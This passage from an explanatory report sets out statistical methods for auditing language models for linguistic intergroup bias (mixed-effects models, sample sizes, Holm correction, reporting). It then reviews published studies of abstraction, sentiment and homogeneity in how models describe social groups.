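If a text lacks positive or negative content, its score for that valence should therefore be left blank rather than set to zero. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues seem to have excluded such texts, since 78 participants remained after two exclusions but the degrees of freedom of their main test imply only 66. Exclusion avoids false zeros, but if a model rarely criticizes anyone, the few texts with both praise and criticism may not be typical. When each text retells a single supplied act, the auditor doesn't need both valences in one text and can average the scores for good and bad acts separately.

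### A model for repeated descriptions

The 1,440 texts from the LIB test with northern and southern Italians aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they come from 24 acts and 288 different prompts, and the audited model answers each prompt five times. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares repeated answers from a model to one person reading 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations from a single person.

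Treating such data as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of a model's score on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. It was 0.44 when each question was treated as independent and 1.34 when the calculation allowed scores on questions about the same passage to be correlated.

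A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating the effects of interest together with the variation between acts and between prompts. For a single speaker, it can take this form:

> score = β₀ + β₁(group) + β₂(valence) + β₃(group × valence) + act + act-by-group + prompt + error

Group is +½ for Alder and −½ for Birch, and valence is +½ for desirable and −½ for undesirable acts. With this coding, β₃ is the interaction from the worked example. The four averages in that example give β₀ = 2.925, β₁ = −0.05, β₂ = 0.25 and β₃ = 0.7. The model writes about both towns at almost the same overall level of abstraction (β₁) and describes good acts slightly more abstractly than bad ones (β₂). The evidence of unequal treatment is β₃.

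The remaining terms are random effects, which describe how scores vary across acts and prompts:

- **Act** allows some behaviors to attract more abstract wording than others, whoever performs them. Queue-jumping has a ready adjective, "rude," while returning a ladder a day early has none.
- **Act-by-group** allows the gap between towns to be larger for some acts than for others.
- **Prompt** allows the five answers to one exact prompt to resemble each other.

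In R, a statistics language, the model takes one line with the lme4 package:

```
lmer(score ~ group * valence + (1 + group | act) + (1 | prompt), data = texts)
```

The design's two requests, a message to a friend and one to a relative, belong in the formula as a fixed effect, because two wordings are too few to estimate how much wordings vary in general. With personas from both towns, the auditor can add a variable for whether the person described belongs to the speaker's town. The interaction of this variable with valence estimates the LIB, and the interaction of group with valence estimates the preference for one town regardless of the speaker's own.

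The act-by-group term matters most and is easy to leave out. Each act is either good or bad, so the interaction compares the gap between towns across 12 good acts with the gap across 12 bad acts. If one bad act produces "rude" only for Birch, every retelling of that act repeats the same quirk. Without the term, these retellings count as independent evidence and the confidence interval becomes too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six models on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro and showed, using its own faulty first attempt as the example, that the choice of random effects can change which rankings are believable.

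An auditor who doesn't want to fit a mixed model can do nearly the same thing with averages. For each act, the auditor subtracts the average Birch score from the average Alder score, then uses a t-test to compare the 12 differences for good acts with the 12 for bad acts. Lin points out that averaging is mathematically equivalent to the more complex model when every cluster has the same number of observations. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such comparisons.

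The mixed model works better when refusals leave gaps in the data or there are many groups. *DEPART* (2026) used one to compare 7 models across 54 languages, because separate estimates for hundreds of combinations would have been unstable. Random effects pull estimates toward zero where data are sparse. In an audit of 50 nationalities, this would keep a nationality with few usable texts from ranking first by chance.

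### How many texts and acts

The hand-coded indices in Collins and Boyd had a standard deviation of 1.89. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference of 0.3 between the average indices of two independent sets of texts, with an 80% chance of success (the power) and a two-sided 5% significance test. Taking the standard deviation as 1.9, the number of texts needed in each set is:

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 630

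The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Each of these texts must contain both good and bad content. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many texts. By the same calculation, an experiment the size of Collins and Boyd's could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2.

The figure of 630 assumes hand coding. If a program's index correlates with the hand-coded one at *r* and its errors are unrelated to the group, the auditor needs 1 ÷ *r*² times as many texts. That means about 3,000 texts in each set for the best of the eight pipelines and about 5,000 for the worst.

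But the standard deviation of 1.9 probably overstates how much indices vary in an audit. If Collins and Boyd's data do contain zeros, the zeros widen the range, and Lin notes that models tend to give less varied answers than people do. Lin recommends estimating the variation from a pilot with the model being audited and planning around the number of independent units, which are acts in the matched design.

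A version of Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to acts, shows the difference this makes:

> acts of each valence = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the interaction to be detected, *K* is the number of tellings of each act for each group, σ is the standard deviation among tellings of the same act, and ω is the standard deviation of the between-group gap across acts. The table is based on assumed values of σ = 0.8 and ω = 0.3.

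| Acts of each valence | Tellings per act and group | Total texts | Interaction detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 480 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50 | 2,400 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 10 | 960 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.29 |

Doubling the number of acts helps as much as asking for five times as many tellings. With 12 acts of each valence, even unlimited tellings couldn't bring the smallest detectable interaction below about 0.34, because the differences between acts would remain. On these assumptions, the Italian design has only about a 35% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.3 for any one speaker. An auditor who expects a bias that small should write about 40 acts of each valence.

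We can't estimate σ from the 144-text pilot, because the model describes each act only once for each speaker and group. Having it describe some of the acts several times would fix this. Miller advises against reducing σ by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because this can shift the average score and increase the variation between items. It also means testing the model under a setting that its users may never encounter.

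### Length, repeated testing and reruns

A trait word raises a text's average score less when the text is long. Suppose that a model calls both a man from Alder and a man from Birch "rude," but mentions two physical acts by the first and six by the second. The Alder text scores (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.0 and the Birch text scores (6 × 1 + 4) ÷ 7 = 1.4. Readers of either text learn that the man is rude, so the auditor should also report how many trait words each text contains.

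Adding text length to the statistical model adjusts for such differences, but it can also remove part of the bias from the estimate. If a language model explains Alder's bad acts at length but writes only "He is rude" about Birch, it uses the extra length to make Alder's behavior concrete. The auditor should report the estimate with and without the adjustment and describe any difference in length between the groups.

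An audit with three parts (LIB, LEB and invented towns), three speakers and four language models produces 36 significance tests. If no bias existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would still be 84%. Lin recommends naming one or a few main tests in advance and correcting those with Holm's method, which goes through the p-values from the smallest up. With three tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. If the p-values were 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first would be significant, because 0.030 is above 0.025. The auditor should label comparisons not named in advance as exploratory.

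Scoring choices create more room for false results. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among their coder models and prompts, a researcher could reverse the direction of 68.3% of real, statistically significant differences and hide 98.1% of real effects. They recommend registering the choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. For the Italian audit, the plan could look like this:

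| Choice | Main analysis | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Left out | Nouns that categorize people count as 5 |
| Weights | 1 to 4 | Share of coded words that are adjectives |
| Valence | From the supplied act | From ratings of each statement |
| Softened acts | Left out and counted separately | Included under the act's valence |
| Coder | The verb list or model named in advance | A second measure or model |
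| Length | All texts | Texts of similar length |

The auditor should compare the size and direction of the estimates across the reruns rather than just count how many are significant. An interaction that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when softened acts are excluded is fairly stable. If it falls from 0.7 to −0.1 when the coder changes, the result depends on the coder, and someone needs to read the texts on which the two coders disagree.

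Researchers can also use hand-coded texts to correct the main estimate. Suppose the program's scores give an interaction of 0.70 over all the texts. In a random sample that people have also coded, the program's scores give 0.65 and the human scores give 0.40. The program overstates the interaction by 0.25 in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from the sample, which can be large.

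*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) explains that the correction works only if the auditor knows each text's chance of entering the sample and that chance is above zero for every text. The auditor can oversample difficult texts if the calculation gives them proportionally less weight, but can't just pick texts that look interesting. When the sampling is sound, the method behind the R package dsl estimates the right value even if the program's codes are badly wrong, according to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*.

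### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recompute the estimate and to see how it could be wrong:

- the average, the number of texts and the number of acts in each cell
- both bias indices and the interaction, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated acts and prompts
- refusals, softened acts and texts without content of one valence, by group
- agreement with human coders in each cell
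- the planned analysis and every rerun, including those that contradict it
- the exact model version, settings and dates, with all prompts and raw texts

The dates matter because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Lin also advises limiting claims to the behavior that researchers tested. For example, a report could say "In retellings of 80 matched acts, the gap in abstraction between good and bad behavior was 0.45 points more favorable to Alder than to Birch (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.75)" rather than "The model is prejudiced against people from Birch," which goes well beyond the evidence.

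A null result should be reported with its interval, just as a positive result should. An interaction of 0.05 with an interval from −0.10 to 0.20 rules out a bias of 0.3 in these tasks. The same estimate with an interval from −0.50 to 0.60 leaves open a bias nearly as large as the one in the worked example, in either direction.

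## What studies of language models have found

No published study seems to have compared how abstractly a language model's text describes good and bad behavior by two groups, as a test of linguistic intergroup bias requires. The closest study tested for linguistic expectancy bias and found small differences that ran in opposite directions in two families of models. The better-known studies of "us" and "them" in language models measured how positive or negative the text was.

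### The closest test

Sommerauer and colleagues wanted stereotypes that people apply to themselves, so they collected 867 comments from a Reddit thread about which stereotype was "100% accurate about you." From these comments, they got 710 pairs of a category and an attribute, such as "German" and "always on time." Nationality, gender and race were the most common categories, but the pairs also covered astrological signs and Jeep owners.

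The six models, all from 2024, wrote about people who had the stereotypical attribute, lacked it or had an unrelated one. They wrote as the plain AI assistant and as the 11 personas, producing more than 150,000 texts in total.

If the models had an LEB, their language should be least concrete for the stereotypical attributes. These are the average concreteness ratings for the plain assistant, on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete):

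| Model | Stereotypical | Negated | Unrelated | Negated minus stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.10 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.84 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.99 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.96 | −0.06 |

A positive difference in the last column fits the LEB. The differences are positive for all three Llama models and negative for all three Qwen models. They are statistically significant for the smallest Llama model and for every Qwen model, so three of the four significant results contradict the LEB. Sommerauer and colleagues treat all six differences as negligible.

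The other two measures varied even less. Average specificity stayed between 2.09 and 2.19 for the assistant. It differed significantly only between the stereotypical and negated attributes in the two mid-sized models (by 0.05 and 0.03, in the direction of the LEB). Negations made up 1–3% of the words when the prompt contained a negation and were almost absent otherwise.

The negated condition is a poor comparison because its prompts also produced much shorter texts. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote as a political persona, its texts averaged about 140 tokens (words or pieces of words) for stereotypical attributes, 134 for unrelated ones and 67 for negated ones. Any difference in concreteness could come from the shorter length or from the unusual task of describing someone by what they are not.

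The unrelated attributes make a cleaner comparison. In the full results that Sommerauer and colleagues published, each Llama model wrote about 0.04 to 0.08 points less concretely about stereotypical attributes than about unrelated ones, averaged over the assistant and all the personas. The researchers don't discuss this pattern, which held for all three sets of unrelated attributes they tried. The Qwen models wrote more concretely about stereotypical attributes, but only by about 0.02 points or less.

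The Llama models may therefore have a slight LEB. The attributes alone can't easily explain the pattern, since both families presumably received the same ones. But a gap of 0.08 is small compared with the standard deviation of the Reddit comments' ratings, which was 0.52, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for the assistant alone. Concreteness ratings also don't show whether a text describes an act as a trait, so determining whether the models have an LEB would require LCM scores.

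The models may also not have learned the stereotypes in question. Sommerauer and colleagues had them fill in the blank in sentences such as "I am ___ and I am always on time." The best result was 86 exact matches with the categories from Reddit. When the models had to supply the attribute for a given category, they never produced more than two exact matches.

Some of those failures show only that the task was hard, since many kinds of people are always on time. But the LEB depends on what the writer expects. If a model doesn't associate Jeep owners with an attribute that a Jeep owner mentioned on Reddit, that attribute is as unexpected for the model as an unrelated one, and the LEB predicts no difference between the two.

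### Is uniformly abstract text biased?

Sommerauer and colleagues' results don't support the stronger conclusion they drew from the small differences, which is that all the texts, whatever the group and attribute, are abstract enough to convey "stereotyped, biased descriptions."

The LEB is a difference in abstraction between conditions, so a model that describes a punctual German and a German who hates mice in equally abstract language has not shown it, however abstract that language is. The researchers suggest that such texts might still lead readers to generalize about Germans, but they had no readers judge the texts. The texts also aren't especially abstract. Their ratings cluster around 3, the middle of the scale, and the researchers describe the texts as "mildly concrete."

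The human baseline isn't a useful comparison because it comes from another genre. In the Reddit comments, which averaged 27 tokens, people described themselves in the first person. The models wrote character sketches of other people, usually several times as long. The comments were more concrete on average (3.35) than the texts from either family of models (3.06 for Llama and 2.92 for Qwen), but the difference in genre could easily explain this.

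The baseline also can't be used to estimate how large an LEB people would have had, because every comment was about a stereotype the writer accepted and there are no human texts about negated or unrelated attributes. Sommerauer and colleagues regard the comments' relatively concrete language as consistent with stereotyping, and the models' less concrete language as a sign of it too. If both interpretations are accepted, no score on this measure could have been evidence that a model doesn't stereotype. Texts that people wrote in response to the same prompts would be a better baseline.

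Two errors from the preprint remain in the published version. The paper reports that the Qwen texts scored 1.21 points below the human comments on concreteness, but its own averages (2.92 and 3.35) give a gap of 0.43, so the error makes the texts look much more abstract than they were. The main table of results also gives Llama 3.1 8B the same assistant scores as Llama 3.1 70B. The appendix gives different scores for the 8B model, and the table above uses those. Neither error affects the comparison between conditions.

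The study also can't test the full LIB because it didn't separate desirable from undesirable attributes. The dataset and code are public, so other researchers could have people rate the attributes, generate new texts and score them with the LCM. They would have to check for softened descriptions.

### When the persona belongs to the group

Three of the personas matched groups in the dataset (Generation X, Millennials and Generation Z), so Sommerauer and colleagues could check whether a model writes differently about its persona's own group. Apparently, it did not. When Llama 3.1 70B described Millennials with stereotypical attributes, its descriptions scored 3.02 for concreteness with a Millennial persona and between 3.03 and 3.07 with personas from the other generations. For Qwen2.5 72B, the scores were 2.88 and between 2.88 and 2.92.

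These comparisons seem to be based on very few texts, so a single unusual text could change an average considerably. The average text lengths for Generation X are all whole or half numbers, which suggests two texts for each combination of persona and condition. The averages for Generation Z suggest three. Llama's Generation X persona scored 2.73 for its own group's stereotypical attributes and 3.40 for unrelated ones.

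The researchers expected less abstract language about the ingroup in general, but the LIB predicts this only for undesirable behavior. A comparison that mixes desirable and undesirable behavior can miss even a large LIB, and using more texts wouldn't have fixed this problem.

Personas changed how the models wrote overall. Llama 3.1 70B's concreteness for stereotypical attributes fell from 3.00 as an assistant to an average of 2.84 as a political persona, and to 2.76 as a libertarian. The Qwen models mostly stayed within 0.05 points of their scores as an assistant. A shift that affects descriptions of every group is a difference in style, not evidence of intergroup bias.

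The content changed more. Sommerauer and colleagues rated how similar the personas' texts were to the assistant's on a scale from 1 (different) to 5 (the same), and the averages were 2.7 for stereotypical attributes, 2.3 for unrelated ones and 3.2 for negated ones. They also noticed recurring themes, such as resilience to hardship in texts about marginalized groups. Readers could learn a stereotype from such a theme even if the wording were no more abstract than usual.

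### "We are" and "They are"

The study most likely to be cited as evidence of the LIB in language models is by Hu and colleagues, who compared the sentiment of sentences beginning "We are" and "They are." The published version, from December 2024, covers 77 models, 56 of which simply continued those openings. Each model produced 2,000 usable sentences, and a classifier labeled each one positive, neutral or negative.

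Of the 56 models, 52 were significantly more likely to write positive sentences about "we," and 50 were significantly more likely to write negative sentences about "they." The researchers report these gaps as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means there is no gap.

| Source of the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" against "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" against "we" |
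|---|---|---|
| 56 models continuing "We are" or "They are" | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human text from the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

With an odds ratio of 1.93, if 30% of a model's "they" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "we" sentences would be, which is about 1.5 times the share rather than almost twice.

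The gaps depended heavily on training. Models tuned to follow instructions or match people's preferences generally had smaller gaps, and in some the gap was not statistically significant. When Hu and colleagues trained 12 small models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, the odds ratios rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for positive "we" sentences and from 1.83 to 6.50 for negative "they" sentences.

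They then repeated this training on filtered tweets, using the smallest version of GPT-2. Removing half of the positive tweets about "we," half of the negative tweets about "they," or half of both made little difference. Removing all of both kinds returned the gaps to about their level before the training, or lower, and almost eliminated the gap for positive sentences. So the bias came largely from those tweets, at least in this small model.

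It's easy to see why people connect these results with the LIB. Hu and colleagues mention in their introduction that people describe an outgroup's bad behavior more abstractly, and their preprint describes the work as building on laboratory research on "linguistic intergroup bias." They also compare an ingroup with an outgroup and separate positive from negative sentences, which makes the design look like a test of the LIB. But they never scored how abstract the sentences were:

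| Sentence | Sentiment | LCM value |
|---|---|---|
| "We are generous." | Positive | 4 |
| "We are carrying her bags." | Positive | 1 |
| "They are rude." | Negative | 4 |
| "They are kicking our door." | Negative | 1 |

Suppose a model writes only sentences with adjectives, and 70% of its "we" sentences and 40% of its "they" sentences are positive. Its odds ratio is (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 3.5, a large gap in sentiment. But every sentence scores 4 for abstraction, so the model shows no linguistic intergroup bias.

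Suppose that half of another model's statements about each group are positive. It uses adjectives to praise "us" and criticize "them", and physical verbs to criticize "us" and praise "them". Its odds ratio would be 1, but its LIB would be the largest possible with a scale from 1 to 4.

The sentiment results still give some reason to look for the LIB. If the bias comes mostly from people expecting better behavior from their own group, a model's text that reflects that expectation might also show the bias. But the students in Harris's arbitrary groups rated their own group more favorably without describing it more abstractly, so a model's text could show the gap in sentiment without the LIB.

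### Hostility scores and political personas

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with five newer models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Grok 3. They measured sentiment and also had GPT-4.1 score each sentence from 0 to 100 for ingroup favoritism or hostility to the outgroup. Its scores differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average.

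The models' average favoritism scores ranged from 53 to 85. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it was judging its own sentences. The researchers report that every model except DeepSeek 3.1 showed hostility to the outgroup. It's unclear what standard they used, because DeepSeek's hostility score (60.5) was well above GPT-4.1's (45.2).

Personas had a large effect on the scores. GPT-4.1 scored 87.2 for hostility with a conservative persona in US politics and 68.6 with a liberal one. Conservative personas also scored higher for hostility with DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 3.1. Liberal personas generally showed at least as much favoritism toward their own side as conservative personas did.

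Some of this effect probably arises because a political persona changes whom "they" refers to, from nobody in particular to political opponents, as well as who is speaking. The words closest to "they" in the models' sentences included "lovely," "gorgeous" and "dancing" without a persona, while the closest words with a political persona included "hypocritical" and "intolerant."

Some of the words that Prama and colleagues list suggest abstract language because they are nouns that put people in categories. "Champions," "believers" and "advocates" appeared only in sentences about "we," and "hypocrites" only in sentences about "they." But such nouns fit naturally after "We are" and "They are," and the list doesn't show how the models worded criticism of "us" or praise of "them."

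Further training reduced the scores sharply. In the default setting, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model's favoritism score fell from 64.1 to 22.6, and its hostility score fell from 75.4 to 18.4. Putting a few examples in the prompt helped much less. Neither the further training nor the filtering by Hu and colleagues has been shown to affect abstraction. A model trained to avoid hostile sentences could still use abstract wording, such as writing that the tenant from Birch "is unpunctual."

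*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* examined 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models. Instruction tuning often reduced the gap in sentiment between ingroup and outgroup, but the gap in toxicity was more persistent. Since these two measures of negativity can respond differently to the same training, a measure of abstraction could differ from both.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) looked for the source of the sentiment gap inside four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. The responsible connections were few and mostly in the middle and later layers. Altering them reduced the gap more than altering the same number of random connections did, but it also made the models substantially worse at general language tasks. The same method could in principle locate the source of an LIB in a model shown to have one.

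Personas can also reduce bias. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, seven models matched words from Straattaal, an urban youth vernacular, with people's names. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 out of a maximum of 1 for stereotypical matches. The models scored lower when they answered as members of the group than as outsiders or with no stated membership.

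A persona's membership in a group can affect what a model associates with that group, although Sommerauer and colleagues found no effect on concreteness. The studies used different models, groups and tasks, and the concreteness comparison involved very few texts, so it is too early to conclude that personas change a model's stated attitudes but not its wording.

### Less varied descriptions of some groups

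Researchers have also tested whether models describe the members of some groups as more alike than the members of others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each group in each of 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story.

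To measure how alike the texts were, they turned each one into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning and grammar. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt:

> similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the two texts. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described someone who overcame stereotypes.

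The average similarity between texts was 0.33 standard deviations higher for African Americans than for White Americans, 0.31 higher for Asian Americans and 0.18 higher for Hispanic Americans. These gaps also appeared with six other ways of computing the embeddings. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and there was no such gap among White Americans.

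The paper's very small standard errors overstate its precision, because the almost 13 million pairs it analyzes come from only 52,000 texts, each of which appears in 499 pairs. This probably doesn't matter much for the racial gaps, which are large and consistent, but the small gap between men and women is less certain.

A later study by Lee and Jeon, cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), found that text about minority identities was more predictable, which fits these results.

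This kind of bias resembles the LIB because both involve generalization, but similar texts suggest that all members of a group are alike, while abstract words suggest that one person behaves the same way on all occasions. If a model wrote 500 times that a man from Birch carried a neighbor's bags upstairs, the texts would be as similar as possible but still be at the concrete end of the LCM. If it called one man from Birch kind, another rude and a third shy, the texts would be more varied but completely abstract.

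Lee and colleagues also didn't compare good behavior with bad. Their results are a reason to report how varied a model's descriptions are separately from how abstract they are.

### Abstract concepts and men

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan, November 2026) directly examines abstraction, but in concepts instead of descriptions. It uses human concreteness ratings for about 103,000 English words and phrases, and measures how strongly 12 language models associate each one with men or women.

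In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to have more masculine associations, with an average correlation of −0.174 between masculinity and concreteness. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among words for acts of communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and feminine, while "justify" and "condone" were abstract and masculine.

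The correlation was weaker for single words (−0.085) than for phrases (−0.252). The single-word correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for properties such as word frequency, length and valence, although one of the 12 models showed a small effect in the opposite direction. Adjusting for the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in the phrases reduced the phrase correlation by about half.

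Language models also showed the pattern in word association tasks, where they gave more masculine answers to abstract words, as people did.

The finding is about which concepts are associated with which gender, regardless of who is being described or what they did, so it does not show that models describe men's behavior more abstractly. The analyses by topic and part of speech even excluded nouns for people.

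Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan also use a definition of "abstract" that partly conflicts with the LCM's. In the concreteness ratings, verbs are more abstract than nouns for physical things (averages of 2.91 and 4.34), and verbs had more masculine associations. The LCM places action verbs at the concrete end and adjectives near the abstract end. Adjectives were also rated as abstract but had no masculine associations. A text about a man with more action verbs could therefore fit their finding and still score as more concrete on the LCM.

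An auditor who uses concreteness ratings to compare texts about men and women might find a difference that comes from the texts' topics. If a model writes about a man's theories and a woman's garden, the text about the man will probably be rated more abstract, even if both texts describe single acts. Giving the model the same acts to describe for both people removes most of this problem.

### Tests of newer models

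A test of the LIB needs matched texts, which are not hard to produce. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) generated pairs of texts that describe comparable situations and differ only in the group they mention. They looked for expressions that appear disproportionately often with one group, and ranked passages so that experts could read the most suspicious ones first.

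Their method generalizes the wording before counting it, so that similar expressions count as one pattern. These "linguistic abstractions" are not levels of the LCM, and the method doesn't give a text an abstraction score. It might still detect the LIB if a model consistently used one kind of wording for one group's faults, but someone would have to sort the results by valence and word type to see it.

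As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test that has gone further, for either current frontier models or older ones. The existing studies leave out different parts of it:

| Study | Models tested | What the study measured | What a test of the LIB would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerauer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 (2024) | Concreteness, specificity and negation | LCM scores, and good and bad behavior by each group |
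| Hu and colleagues | 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Gemma (2019–2024) | Sentiment | Abstraction scores for fixed acts |
| Prama and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and four others (2024–2025) | Sentiment, and bias as scored by GPT-4.1 | Abstraction scores for fixed acts |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (July 2023) | Similarity between texts | Abstraction scores, and good and bad behavior by each group |
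| Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan | 12 language models of different ages | Gender associations of abstract concepts | Descriptions of what people did |

Most of these models are at least two years old, and even the newest in the sentiment studies date from 2025. Developers have since changed how they train models, so the numbers in this section may not hold for current models.

The evidence doesn't settle whether newer models would show more or less linguistic intergroup bias. Tuning tends to shrink gaps in sentiment, and a model whose text is positive about nearly everyone has fewer chances to describe anyone's faults in trait words. But tuning mostly rewards answers that people prefer, and a person who sees one polite answer at a time can't notice that the model worded the same act differently for someone else. Training could therefore remove most of a model's open hostility without removing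 this difference in wording.
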